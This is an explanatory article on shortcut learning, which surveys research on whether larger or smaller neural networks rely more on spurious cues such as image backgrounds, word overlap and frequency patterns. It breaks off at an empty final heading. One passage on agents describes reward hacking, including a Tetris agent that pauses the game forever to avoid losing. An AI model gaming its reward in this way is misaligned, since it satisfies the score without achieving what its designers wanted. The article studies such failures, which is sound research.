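# Does Limited Model Capacity Make Shortcut Solutions More Attractive?

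## What shortcuts are and what counts as capacity

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training sets these numbers so that the network's outputs match the answers in a collection of examples. Often more than one rule will produce those answers. A shortcut is a decision rule that scores well on the training distribution (data of the same kind as the training examples) but fails when an accidental regularity in that data no longer holds. The name comes from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which collected cases from across the field. In one case, a network for detecting pneumonia in X-ray scans had learned to recognize the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible in the image, and based its predictions on that hospital's pneumonia rate. It did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals.

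Small networks may be more prone to shortcuts than large ones because they have fewer parameters for representing a complicated rule, and so may rely on a simple cue more often. But large networks could instead be more prone to them, because they have room to use the cue and also memorize the examples where it fails. Which is true matters to anyone who compresses a model to run on a phone, or who expects a larger model to be free of a smaller one's faults.

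### Birds and backgrounds

A much-used laboratory case is an image dataset by the name of Waterbirds. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made it by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new scenery: ocean or lake for water, bamboo or broadleaf forest for land. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training images 95% of the waterbirds sit on water and 95% of the landbirds on land, which sorts the 4,795 pictures into four groups. *ExMap* (2024), a later paper on spurious correlations, lists their sizes:

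| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 |

The background matches the label in two of these groups, the majority groups, which total 4,555 images. The minority groups are the 184 landbirds on water and the 56 waterbirds on land. The core feature is the property of the input that the task's designers want the model to use, here the bird's own appearance. The background is a spurious feature because it correlates with the label in training but does not determine it. A spurious correlation can still be real. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) points out that waterbirds do appear on water more often in nature, and that if the task were to classify habitats, the background would be the core feature and the bird would be the spurious one.

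Ordinary training goes by the name of empirical risk minimization, or ERM. It looks for the parameters $w$ that make the average loss over all $n$ training examples as small as possible:

$$\hat{R}(w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(w; x_i, y_i)$$

Here $\ell$ measures how far the network's output for image $x_i$ is from the correct label $y_i$. Consider a rule that used nothing but the background. It would get 95% of the training images right and every single minority image wrong, and the average would hardly register the failure, since the 56 waterbirds on land carry 1.2% of the total weight. For this reason researchers also report worst-group error, the highest error rate among the four groups:

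$$\mathrm{Err}_{\mathrm{wg}}(w) = \max_{g}\; \Pr[\,\text{wrong label} \mid \text{group } g\,]$$

The background rule has an average error of 5% and a worst-group error of 100%. Sagawa and colleagues spread the test birds evenly over both backgrounds so that they could measure the rare groups. Three species labeled "waterbird" in the dataset should be labeled "landbird", so small differences in worst-group error on the original labels deserve little weight. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) corrected this known mistake for a retest.

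A test set drawn from the same source as the training data would not expose the background rule. Geirhos and colleagues illustrate this with a toy network that tells stars from moons. In training, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. The network learned the location, and its accuracy fell to chance when location no longer predicted the shape. Counting white pixels would also have worked on the training images, because the moons were smaller. Nothing in those images showed that shape was the right basis for the decision. The toy network was fully connected. A convolutional network, which applies the same filters all over the image, could not have taken this shortcut. That difference comes from design rather than size, so studies that compare a small network of one kind with a large network of another call for caution.

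### What "bigger" can mean

Capacity is the range of functions that a network can represent and learn. Experimenters can't measure this range directly, so they vary something they can count: width (the number of units in a layer), depth (the number of layers), or the total number of parameters, which grows with both. Extra depth adds more successive steps of computation, while extra width adds more features at each step.

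"Model size" can mean two different things even within one paper. In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) varied the width of a whole image network from 1 to 96 for a task on celebrity faces. For Waterbirds, they kept a pretrained 18-layer network fixed, passed its output through between 1 and 10,000 random projections, and trained only a simple classifier on top. Larger Waterbirds models did worse on the worst group when training gave the minority groups extra weight, but even the small models used visual features that a full-size network had learned elsewhere. They are therefore poor evidence on whether a small network could learn to recognize birds from pixels.

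Parameters also store information. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained transformers, the design behind most language models, on random sequences. These contain no pattern to learn, so anything a model retains is memorized. Their GPT-style models could store about 3.6 bits per parameter. In half precision, the figure stayed between 2.9 and 3.9 across depths of one to eight layers and widths of 32 to 256. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used the same approach with another family of transformers and found 0.78 bits per parameter, so models with equal parameter counts can have different storage capacities. Either rate leaves ample room to memorize the exceptions to a shortcut. A list marking which 240 of the 4,795 Waterbirds images break the background rule takes about 1,370 bits, which would fit in fewer than two thousand parameters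 if image networks stored information as these transformers do.

A network is overparameterized when it is large enough to reach zero training error, if necessary by memorizing individual examples. Whether it can do so depends on its data and training as well as its size. In 2019, Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 (a standard 50-layer image network) on Waterbirds, and it fit all four training groups perfectly. When they penalized large weights much more heavily, still under ERM, the same network with the same number of parameters classified only 35.7% of its worst training group correctly.

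Pruning removes weights from a network, usually after training, and the number of weights that remain is another measure of size. Comparing it with the other measures can be misleading, because a pruned network with a million weights keeps part of a solution that a larger network learned, while a network that started with a million weights had to learn its solution at that size.

A larger language model is not necessarily more capable, though people often treat the two terms as synonyms. *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024) defines a model's effective parameter size as the number of parameters a reference model would need to match its benchmark performance, and its capability density as that number divided by its actual parameter count. Among recent open models, density doubled about every three months, so a small new model can outscore a large old one.

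Factual knowledge, by contrast, closely follows model size. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) asked 93 models of known size factual questions of graded obscurity and found that accuracy rose almost linearly with the logarithm of parameter count ($R^2 = 0.91$). In a similar set of models with known release dates, he found no detectable gain over time at a given size. For mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each word, total parameter count predicted knowledge better than active parameter count did ($R^2$ of 0.67 against 0.41). A finding that more capable models do something more often is therefore evidence about capacity only if the study held the model generation and training recipe fixed.

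### Agents and flawed rewards

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by scoring what it does. The score is the proxy reward, and the outcome the designers want is the true reward. Reward hacking, or specification gaming, means raising the proxy reward without achieving that outcome. Geirhos and colleagues cite a Tetris-playing algorithm that learned to pause the game, and so never lost.

Pausing to get a high score has been counted as a kind of shortcut learning, and it is similar in that the agent scores well without doing the task. But the background of a Waterbirds photograph is there in every example, whether or not the network uses it. An agent can learn to pause only after it has happened to pause at the right moment and been rewarded, and finding that moment may take some skill.

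The two cases also differ in where the flaw is. The Waterbirds labels are correct except for a few species, so training penalizes the background rule on the 240 minority images. In the Tetris case, the score itself is wrong. An agent that maximizes it perfectly pauses the game forever, and training never penalizes this.

### Four questions in one

Whether small models take more shortcuts involves several questions that may have different answers. One is whether the network can compute the intended rule at all. If it is too small to tell a gull from a crow across poses and lighting, it can use only the background, and more capacity should help. Another is which rule the network learns when it could compute either the intended rule or the shortcut. Trained networks tend toward simple functions among those that fit the data, a tendency known as simplicity bias, and it is not obvious in advance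 whether extra size strengthens or weakens it.

A network that classifies by background must either misclassify the 240 minority images, which are exceptions to its rule, or memorize them. Memorizing them takes spare capacity and lets the network reach a perfect training score while still relying on the background. For agents, the relevant abilities are finding the exploit and doing the task honestly. A more capable agent is more likely to be able to do both, so the outcome may depend on which it can do first.

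### Reliance or inability

If a small network scores lower than a large one on a challenge test where the usual cue doesn't help, the small one may depend more on the cue, or it may just be worse at the task. The stars-and-moons result is ambiguous in the same way if we look only at the challenge score. Location is uninformative in that test, so a network that relied on location would end up guessing, and so would one that had learned nothing useful.

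A test can detect reliance on a cue by making the cue point to the wrong answer. With two equally likely answers, guessing gives about 50%, while a network that follows the cue scores near zero. Accuracy well below chance therefore shows reliance on the cue, whereas accuracy near chance could come from guessing. After a single pass through the Waterbirds training images, the ERM network of Sagawa and colleagues had an average test accuracy of 93.8% and a worst-group accuracy of 6.7%. Always guessing "landbird" would give an average of only 77%, so the network must have been following the background. After full training, the figures were 97.3% and 60.0%. The 60% alone doesn't show reliance on the background, because a network that ignored the background could also score 60% if those birds were hard to classify. Telling these explanations apart requires comparing that score with accuracy on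 the same kind of bird against its usual background.

That comparison is close to the formal definition in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026), under which a predictor relies on a spurious feature if its output varies with that feature while the core feature stays fixed. Write $h(z)$ for the prediction and $\bar h(z_{\text{core}})$ for its average over all values of the spurious feature. If the spurious feature adds nothing about the target $y$ in deployment once the core feature is known, the squared error splits in two:

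$$\mathbb{E}\big[(h(z)-y)^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(\bar h(z_{\text{core}})-y)^2\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[(h(z)-\bar h(z_{\text{core}}))^2\big]$$

The last term is the error added by relying on the shortcut. The term before it is the error that would remain if the effect of that reliance were averaged out, and it includes errors the model makes because it can't do the task. A raw score on a challenge test combines the two.

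Reliance and inability can also occur in the same network, and the best demonstration comes from language. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) studied models that judge whether one sentence implies another. A model can take a shortcut by assuming that a sentence implies any other sentence made up of its words. This word-overlap cue fails on pairs such as "The doctor was paid by the actor" and "The doctor paid the actor". The study generated 30,000 test pairs, and in half of them this cue or a narrower version of it gave the wrong answer. Four models that scored well on the ordinary test were nearly always right where the cue was right, but their accuracy was mostly below 10% where it was wrong. Crowdworkers also found the pairs hard, with 76% accuracy overall, but they did about equally well on both halves (75% and 77%), as expected if the pairs were simply difficult.

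One of the four models had no access to word order, so it could not tell who paid whom and could only rely on the cue. BERT, the strongest of the four, scored 0% on pairs that swap subject and object, although earlier work had found that it could tell subjects from objects. McCoy and colleagues then added 30,000 pairs of the test's type to the training data. All the models now did very well, except that the one without word order still failed wherever order mattered. Retraining on counterexamples therefore distinguished the model that could not use word order from those that could, which the similar scores near zero had not done. Some of the gain probably came from familiarity with the sentence templates, since BERT's improvement carried over to only some of the withheld sentence types.

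Image tests, which usually pit an object's shape against its texture, can also mislead. If a network answers "elephant" when shown a cat's shape with an elephant's skin, it has relied on texture, but Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, stress that the network may still represent shape internally. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) treats encoding the spurious feature and forgetting the core feature as separate processes, and finds that encoding occurs mostly in shallow layers and forgetting mostly in deep ones.

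Removing each cue and comparing the drops in accuracy can also mislead unless the removals are equally destructive. An earlier study of that kind had concluded that convolutional networks depend mainly on shape. Jiang and colleagues matched blurring (which removes texture) and distortion (which removes shape) by how much each made the categories harder to tell apart, and found that all five convolutional networks they tested depended more on texture.

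Ratios are especially misleading in comparisons across model sizes. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, give the example of a model that gets 8% of shapes and 2% of textures right and another that gets 80% and 20%. Both have the same "shape bias", yet the weaker one can hardly use either cue. Chance variation between training runs is also a problem. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019) compared versions of BERT with similar scores on the ordinary test and found that their accuracy ranged from 5% to 55% on word-overlap pairs that contradict the cue. The lowest score indicates near-total reliance on the cue, while the highest is indistinguishable from guessing. With only one training run at each size, a difference due to chance could easily look like an effect of capacity.

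## Why training favours simple features, and how that changes with model size

Many networks that take a shortcut are large enough to compute the intended rule. BERT, for example, could tell subjects from objects but still relied on word overlap. Which rule a network learns depends on training, usually by gradient descent, which changes the parameters a little at a time in the direction that lowers the loss. Gradient descent tends to favour simple rules. Researchers often use this simplicity bias to explain why networks large enough to memorize their whole training set still do well on new examples. The bias does harm when the simplest rule that fits the training data is a shortcut.

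### Networks that use only the simplest feature

Testing whether training favours simple features requires a definition of "simple". *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) bases its definition on the decision boundary, the line or surface where a classifier's answer changes. The fewer straight pieces the boundary needs to classify as accurately as the feature allows, the simpler the feature. If positive examples have high values of the feature and negative examples have low ones, one piece separates the classes, and the feature is linear. If the classes alternate along the number line in five bands, an arrangement called a 5-slab, separating them takes four pieces, but either feature can predict the label perfectly.

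Their main synthetic dataset had 50 features, one linear and 49 of the 5-slab kind, each fully predictive on its own. To find out which features a trained network used, they shuffled a feature's values across the test examples, which removed its information about the label, and checked whether the predictions changed. Shuffling the linear feature reduced the network to guessing, while shuffling all 49 slab features at once barely changed the predictions or their confidence. Fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks all behaved this way, as did a network with 2,000 hidden units trained on one linear feature and 249 slab features.

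These networks had enough capacity to learn the slabs. When Shah and colleagues removed the linear feature from the data, the same kinds of network learned the slabs from the same number of examples and reached 100% accuracy. Combining several independently trained networks didn't help, because they all relied on the linear feature.

In an image version of the test, each picture showed a handwritten zero above a car or a handwritten one above a truck. Four standard image networks, including ResNet-50, classified the pictures entirely by the digit. Yet one of them, GoogLeNet, could tell the cars from the trucks with 95.4% accuracy when trained on the vehicles alone. The networks may still pick up more than their predictions show. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) returned to this dataset with a spectral analysis that treats a network's top-ranked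 components as its most important features, and found that networks generally do pick up information about the vehicles.

When the digit predicts every label, a network can fit the training data without using the vehicles. A harder test makes the simple feature less predictive than the complex one. Shah and colleagues added noise to a linear feature so that it could predict only 95% of labels, and paired it with 7-slab features that could predict all of them. They trained six fully connected networks, with one or two hidden layers of 100, 200 or 300 units. Each could reach 100% accuracy using the slabs alone. With the noisy linear feature present, all six scored between 94% and 95% on test data, and they fell to 50% when that feature was shuffled. Their training accuracy was above 98%, so they had memorized most of the training examples for which the linear feature was wrong. An extensive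 search over learning rates and other training settings did not change the outcome.

Tripling the width and doubling the depth therefore made no difference here. The range of sizes is small, though, and real features are rarely so cleanly separated. Shah and colleagues also proved a version of the result for networks with one hidden layer. When such a network is trained on data with one linear feature, one 3-slab feature and $d-2$ pure noise features, its weights on the linear feature end up larger than those on the slab by a factor of roughly $\sqrt{d}$. The proof covers overparameterized networks with up to the order of $d^2/\log d$ hidden units.

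### Counting the cost of a rule in bits

When does training move on from the simple feature? Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, answer by treating learning as data compression. Suppose someone must send the labels of a dataset to a receiver who already has the inputs. The sender can first describe a rule for predicting the labels and then spend further bits on each label, more of them where the rule predicts badly. The best rule is the one with the shortest total message, an idea known as the minimum description length principle. On average over datasets of size $N$, that rule is

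$$\hat{p}_N = \arg\min_{p}\Big[\,L(p) + N \cdot \mathbb{E}_{x}\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p^*_x \,\|\, p_x\big)\Big]$$

Here $L(p)$ is the model cost, the number of bits it takes to describe rule $p$. The other term is the excess data cost, where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the number of extra bits needed per label because the rule's probabilities $p_x$ differ from the true ones, $p^*_x$. The model cost counts once, whereas the excess data cost grows with every example. A simple rule can therefore have the lowest total cost on a small dataset even if it is often wrong, but with enough data a more accurate rule has a lower total despite its longer description.

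Suppose the robust rule takes 2,000 more bits to describe than the shortcut but saves 0.2 bits per example. With 5,000 examples it has saved only 1,000 bits, so the shortcut gives the shorter message. The two messages are the same length at $2{,}000 / 0.2 = 10{,}000$ examples, and beyond that the robust rule gives the shorter one.

The same arithmetic applies to Waterbirds. Listing the exceptions to the background rule takes about 1,370 bits, or 0.29 bits per training image, and even a perfect bird rule could save no more than that. A network that starts from random parameters would therefore need a bird rule that takes at most 1,370 more bits to describe than the background rule. That seems far too little for a rule that has to work across many species and poses, so on this account the network should learn the background rule.

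$L(p)$ can't be read directly off a network, so Marty and colleagues estimate it from how quickly a network learns the rule. They train on larger and larger samples in which only one feature carries information, and add up how much worse each intermediate network predicts the next examples than the finished network does. A rule that takes few examples to learn has a low $L(p)$. $L(p)$ therefore depends on the network and its history as well as on the rule. For instance, pretraining on varied data should lower $L(p)$ for robust rules before training on the task begins, which would ease the problem for a pretrained network on Waterbirds. Changing a network's size could also change $L(p)$, in principle by different amounts for different rules.

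Marty and colleagues colored handwritten digits red or green and trained networks to say whether the digit was below five. The shape always determined the label, while the color matched it in 75% of the training images. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 256 units from scratch on datasets of many sizes, three to ten times at each size. To measure reliance on a feature, they shuffled it across the test images and recorded the drop in accuracy. Networks relied on color when trained on few examples and on shape when trained on many. When color was a less reliable guide to the label, the change to shape happened with fewer examples, as the formula predicts.

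The predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976 across all tested versions of the task. The predictions use measurements of how fast the same kind of network learns each feature in isolation, so the theory explains how two features compete but not why color is easier to learn than shape. The real networks switched gradually and used both features around the switching point, whereas the idealized learner switches completely from one feature to the other at that point.

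### Adding a ceiling on model cost

Marty and colleagues varied the data but used the same network throughout. Extending their account to capacity requires a hard limit $C$ on the model cost, which is not in their paper. The minimum then runs only over rules with $L(p) \le C$.

Suppose the shortcut in the invented example takes 500 bits and the robust rule takes 2,500. A model that can hold at most 1,500 bits cannot fit the robust rule, so it will use the shortcut however many training examples $N$ it gets. A network with too few layers to compute the intended rule has the same problem.

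Limited capacity can also protect a model from spurious cues that are too complicated for it to learn. Marty and colleagues built such a case by adding watermarks to the digit images. The images came in equal numbers from two environments with opposite color codes, so color was useless to a network that could not tell the environments apart. Each watermark was a pattern of 32 black or white pixels in the image's right-hand column, drawn from a bank of 50 random patterns for that environment. A network that had memorized all 100 patterns could identify the environment, decode the color and get every label right. Shape predicted the label only 85% of the time, because the researchers had flipped some of the labels.

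The networks relied on shape at intermediate dataset sizes and shifted to the watermarks when they had enough data. The extra data made them less robust, because the watermark rule fails on images with unfamiliar patterns. Larger banks of patterns delayed the shift. Marty and colleagues remark that exploiting a large bank takes substantially more capacity, though they did not test this on networks of other sizes. A model with too little capacity to memorize the patterns would keep using shape however much data it had.

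Suppose, then, that a watermark rule costs 12,500 bits and saves a further 0.1 bits per example over the robust rule. It overtakes the robust rule at 100,000 examples, if the model can hold it. With these invented costs, the winning rule is:

| Ceiling on model cost | Under 10,000 examples | 10,000 to 100,000 examples | Over 100,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 bits | Shortcut | Shortcut | Shortcut |
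| 5,000 bits | Shortcut | Robust rule | Robust rule |
| 20,000 bits | Shortcut | Robust rule | Watermark rule |

On the largest datasets only the middle-sized model ends up with the robust rule. On the smallest ones, size makes no difference at all.

A small model is more likely to be limited by the kinds of function it can compute than by storage space. Writing out 100 patterns of 32 pixels takes 3,200 bits, and the network in the experiment had more than 850,000 parameters. Even at one bit per parameter, it could store the patterns hundreds of times over, so only a tiny network would run out of space. Most networks in practical use can hold both the shortcut and the robust rule in tasks this simple. When capacity isn't the limit, size can affect the outcome only by changing how easily training finds each rule.

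### Predictivity and availability

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) separates two properties that make a network use a feature. Predictivity is how reliably the feature indicates the label, measured as the probability that the label $y$ ($+1$ or $-1$) has the same sign as the feature's value $z$. Availability is how easily the network can extract the feature from the input. In these terms, a shortcut feature is more available and less predictive than the core feature.

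They generated data in which they could set the two properties independently. Each example was an input of 100 numbers containing a core feature and a shortcut feature. They made the shortcut more available mainly by amplifying it, so that it produced larger differences in the input. Amplification matters because it isn't covered by Shah's definition of simplicity, under which the two features are equally simple: both are linear, and one cut is enough to separate the classes using either. In other runs, they put the core feature through layers of nonlinear transformation, which also increased reliance on the shortcut.

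Some reliance on the shortcut is reasonable in such data because the shortcut carries information. Hermann and colleagues therefore compared each network with the statistically optimal classifier. They scored both from $-1$ (using only the core feature) to $+1$ (using only the shortcut), and called the difference between the scores the network's shortcut bias. The networks favored the more available feature when both were equally predictive, and they favored even a less predictive shortcut when it was amplified enough.

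They then kept the data fixed and varied the network's depth and width. The core feature was right 90% of the time, and the shortcut was right 85% of the time but 64 times more amplified. They report that the bias grew with depth, but they don't report a trend for width. In another comparison, they kept the network at two hidden layers of 128 units and changed only the activation function, the operation that each unit applies to its input. Networks with a linear activation were relatively unbiased, and two nonlinear functions, ReLU (which replaces negative values with zero) and tanh, both produced more bias. A single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce a bias.

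This is the clearest case so far of extra capacity making a shortcut more attractive. Depth and nonlinearity both enlarge the range of functions a network can compute, and both increased the bias. But the core feature in these experiments was linear, so even the simplest network could use it fully, and extra capacity could not improve on that. The result does not apply to tasks like Shah's slabs, where a linear network cannot use the core feature.

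Availability had a similar effect in experiments with images. When ResNet-18, the 18-layer member of the ResNet family, was trained on pictures containing a circle and a square, with the label linked to the color of each shape, it favored the larger shape even when that shape's color was the less reliable guide. On Waterbirds, it relied on the background more than the dataset's statistics justified. Enlarging the birds, blanking out parts of the background, and turning the background gray each made it rely more on the bird. A model's shortcut bias can therefore change a good deal while its size stays the same.

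The optimizer, the procedure that turns gradients into parameter changes, also affects which features a model learns. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compared stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each step from a small batch of examples, with a newer optimizer, Muon, on classifying digits that also carried a spurious pixel. When the pixel was faint, models trained with SGD relied on the digit more than models trained with Muon did. As the pixel became brighter, this reversed, because SGD concentrated on the dominant feature while Muon learned both at once. A comparison of model sizes could therefore give different results with another optimizer or a stronger cue.

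### Why the easy feature comes first

Much of the theory behind these results uses the neural tangent kernel, which measures, for every pair of inputs, how much a small training step on one changes the network's output on the other. In an infinitely wide network, the kernel stays constant during training, which makes the whole course of learning predictable.

Learning then splits into separate patterns, the eigenfunctions of the kernel, and each has a number called an eigenvalue, $\lambda_i$, that sets its speed. With squared-error loss, the share of pattern $i$ that the network has yet to learn after time $t$ is

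$$e^{-\eta \lambda_i t}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. A pattern with ten times the eigenvalue takes a tenth of the time. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, showed which patterns come out on top for a linear network whose training data falls into clusters. If the cluster centers are about equally far from the origin, the largest eigenvalues belong to the features that point toward the largest clusters. In a dataset with a shortcut, those are the majority groups, so the network learns the shortcut first.

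Being first would not matter much if the other features caught up. Lim and colleagues also worked out how much weight each feature has once training has finished. If the cluster centers $\mu_k$ lie in perpendicular directions, the feature for a cluster that holds a share $\pi_k$ of the data, with variance $\sigma_k^2$ around its center, gets a weight of size

$$|w_k| = \frac{\pi_k \lVert \mu_k \rVert}{\sum_i \pi_i \sigma_i^2 + \pi_k \lVert \mu_k \rVert^2}$$

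In an example with two large clusters that each hold 47.5% of the data and two small ones that each hold 2.5%, all centered at distance 1 from the origin, a large cluster's feature gets about 13 times the weight of a small cluster's if the variance is 1. If the variance is 0.01, the ratio is only about 1.4. The imbalance persists after training only when the examples within each cluster differ, as real photographs do. Training methods that keep a network from becoming overconfident did not remove the imbalance in the linear case.

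To check this on a real network, Lim and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-18 on Waterbirds and on a dataset of celebrity faces. They measured how closely different labelings of the images aligned with the top eigenfunctions of the network's kernel. On both datasets, the shortcut labels aligned better than the true labels. Some agreement is unsurprising because they had identified the shortcut labels from the trained network's predictions, but the kernel measurement still helps explain why the network learned the shortcut.

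Hermann and colleagues used the same kernel to analyze their own result. For an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer, they proved that availability causes no bias if the units are linear and does cause one if they are ReLU units. Let $a_s$ and $a_c$ be the amplification of the shortcut and core features, and $\mu_s$ and $\mu_c$ the class averages that set their predictivity. When the shortcut is the more amplified of the two, the network is biased toward it if

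$$a_s\,\mu_s > a_c\,\mu_c$$

If a core feature is right 90% of the time and a shortcut is right 85% of the time, the condition holds once the shortcut is about 1.24 times as amplified as the core feature. The condition indicates the direction of the bias but little about its size. The proof also relies on an approximation to the ReLU kernel and on the examples in each class lying close together.

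Lim and colleagues find shortcut reliance in linear networks, while Hermann and colleagues find almost no bias in them, because the two analyses measure different things. Hermann and colleagues define bias as reliance beyond that of the statistically optimal classifier. The weights in Lim's formula are the optimal ones for a linear network on imbalanced data, so the reliance they show comes from the data. Nonlinear units add further reliance. Both analyses describe networks of unlimited width, so widening a network cannot be expected to remove the preference by itself, but neither analysis compares a narrow network with a wide one.

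### A proof for a harder rule

Linear theory cannot cover cases where the core feature is more complex than the shortcut. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, analyzed one such case without simplifying the network to its kernel. Each input is a list of $d$ values, all $+1$ or $-1$. The label is $+1$ if the first two values differ and $-1$ if they are the same, a rule called exclusive or (XOR). Neither value alone gives any information about the label, so a network has to combine them. The third value, the shortcut, equals the label except in a fraction $\lambda$ of the examples (here $\lambda$ is no longer an eigenvalue). These exceptions are the minority group. The remaining values are noise.

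LaBonte and Muthukumar trained both layers of the network with SGD, using fresh examples at every step. They proved that if exceptions to the shortcut are rare enough (a share well below $1/\log d$), the network still relies on the shortcut after as many training steps as it would need to learn XOR without one. As $d$ grows, its accuracy tends to 100% on the majority group and to zero on the minority. Limited capacity does not explain this failure, because four hidden units are enough to compute XOR and the theorem concerns much wider networks.

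In the proof, this happens because the weights on the shortcut and on the XOR feature both grow exponentially early in training, but the shortcut has a head start of a factor of about $\sqrt{d}$. The shortcut soon dominates the output, and the network classifies nearly all majority examples confidently. Those examples then produce almost no gradient. Since they make up the bulk of the data, little gradient remains to strengthen the XOR feature, and its growth stalls.

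In simulations with $d = 100$ and only ten hidden units, the XOR feature stayed suppressed when 10% of the examples were exceptions to the shortcut. With a larger share of exceptions, several units began to learn XOR after about 500 steps, while others continued to compute the shortcut. These networks could end up classifying both the exceptions and the other examples perfectly.

LaBonte and Muthukumar have no full proof for this case, but an idealized calculation for a single unit suggests how the number of exceptions matters. Once the shortcut has settled, the XOR feature grows at the rate

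$$R(\lambda) = 2\lambda(1-\lambda)\,\log\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}$$

This is about 0.28 when 5% of the examples are exceptions and 0.09 when 1% are, so the intended rule would take roughly three times as long to emerge with 1%. The description-length account leads to a similar expectation, since a rule that corrects fewer mistakes needs more data before it shortens the total description. On both accounts, a network can be large enough for the intended rule and still not learn it because the data contains too few exceptions.

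### Frequency shortcuts in larger image networks

The shortcuts that networks learn from photographs can be hard for people to see. Any image can be broken down into waves of different frequencies. Low frequencies carry broad shapes and gradual shading, and high frequencies carry fine texture. In *What do neural networks learn in image classification?*, Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023) looked for frequency shortcuts, which are small sets of frequencies that a network uses to recognize a particular class.

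Earlier work found that networks learn low frequencies first on tasks with numerical outputs. On artificial images, however, ResNet-18 learned the most distinctive class first, even when that class contained only the highest frequencies. Which feature counts as easy therefore depends on the other classes in the dataset.

For photographs they used ten classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labeled images. For each class they ranked the frequencies by how much the network's loss rose when they removed them, and kept only the top 5%. They then ran all the test images through this filter. If the network still recognized the class, and also mistook filtered images of other things for it, they concluded that it was using a frequency shortcut. The three classes below had the clearest shortcuts in ResNet-18 or in its 50-layer relative, ResNet-50:

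| Class | ResNet-18: recognized | ResNet-18: false alarms | ResNet-50: recognized | ResNet-50: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra | 80% | 11.8% | 16% | 4.9% |
| Airliner | 8% | 0.4% | 54% | 22.0% |
| Container ship | 54% | 18.9% | 70% | 22.9% |

The larger network mostly lost the zebra shortcut, gained one for airliners and kept the one for container ships. A vision transformer, a large network of a different design, was also affected. When Wang and colleagues filtered its test images with frequencies they had identified in a ResNet-18, it still recognized 92% of the container ships and mistook 25% of the other images for container ships.

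ResNet-50 lost the zebra shortcut on the filtered images, but it had not necessarily learned the animal's shape. Wang and colleagues also built a test set of paintings, sketches, toys and other renderings, using horses in place of zebras because they have a similar shape but no stripes. ResNet-18 labeled 2 of the 70 horses as zebras, and ResNet-50 labeled 4. This comparison does not isolate the effect of capacity, because ResNet-50 was also less accurate on the ordinary test images, at 86% against 92% for ResNet-18.

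A later study, *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?* (2025), found a modest benefit from size when it trained several ResNets on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. All of them learned frequency shortcuts for airplanes and birds, but ResNet-34 and ResNet-50 were less affected by them. In Hermann's synthetic data, by contrast, deeper models used shortcuts more. This is likely because the core feature in the synthetic data needed no extra layers, while recognizing a bird by its shape probably needs them.

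## Networks too small to compute the intended rule

Even without a simplicity bias, a network could do no better than a shortcut if the intended rule took more computation than the network could perform. To test whether this happens, researchers need a task with a known shortcut and networks so small that one more layer could let them compute the intended rule.

### The parity of a sum

Chou and Hoang (2026), in *When Data Imbalance Helps*, trained tiny transformers on sequences of five whole numbers from 0 to 19. The network has to say whether the numbers add up to an odd or an even total. The shortcut is to answer with the parity of the largest number, meaning whether that number is odd or even. Changing a single number can turn the shortcut from right to wrong:

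| Sequence | Sum | Largest number | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 8, 14, 5, 17 | 47 (odd) | 17 (odd) | Right |
| 3, 9, 14, 5, 17 | 48 (even) | 17 (odd) | Wrong |

The shortcut works whenever the other four numbers add up to an even total.

A transformer layer has one or more attention heads. Each head takes a weighted average of information from the positions in the sequence, and a small fully connected network then processes the result. The shortcut only requires a head to select the largest number, whereas the sum depends on all five.

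Chou and Hoang varied $r$, the share of the 16,384 training sequences on which the shortcut gives the right answer. Their networks had one or two layers with one or two heads each, and they trained every version from 30 random starting points for 15,000 passes through the data. They tested the networks on 2,048 sequences on which the shortcut is always wrong, and counted a run as a success if the network got all of them right at any of the regular checks during training.

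| Network | $r = 0.5$ | $r = 0.7$ | $r = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, one head | 33% | 7% | 0% |
| One layer, two heads | 10% | 10% | 3% |
| Two layers, one head each | 10% | 27% | 53% |
| Two layers, two heads each | 0% | 43% | 77% |

With $r$ at 0.7 or above, the one-layer networks averaged 90% to 100% accuracy on sequences where the shortcut works and 1% to 20% on the test sequences. The test accuracy is far below chance, so the networks were relying on the shortcut rather than guessing.

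The two-layer failures at $r = 0.5$ are different because these networks didn't learn to add. A shortcut that is right half the time offers nothing to exploit, and the networks with two heads per layer ended up with only about 8% of their attention on the largest number. Making the shortcut right 90% of the time helped these networks learn the intended rule, although one would expect a misleading cue to do the opposite. Balancing the data, a standard remedy for shortcuts, would have removed this benefit.

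### Shortcut saturation

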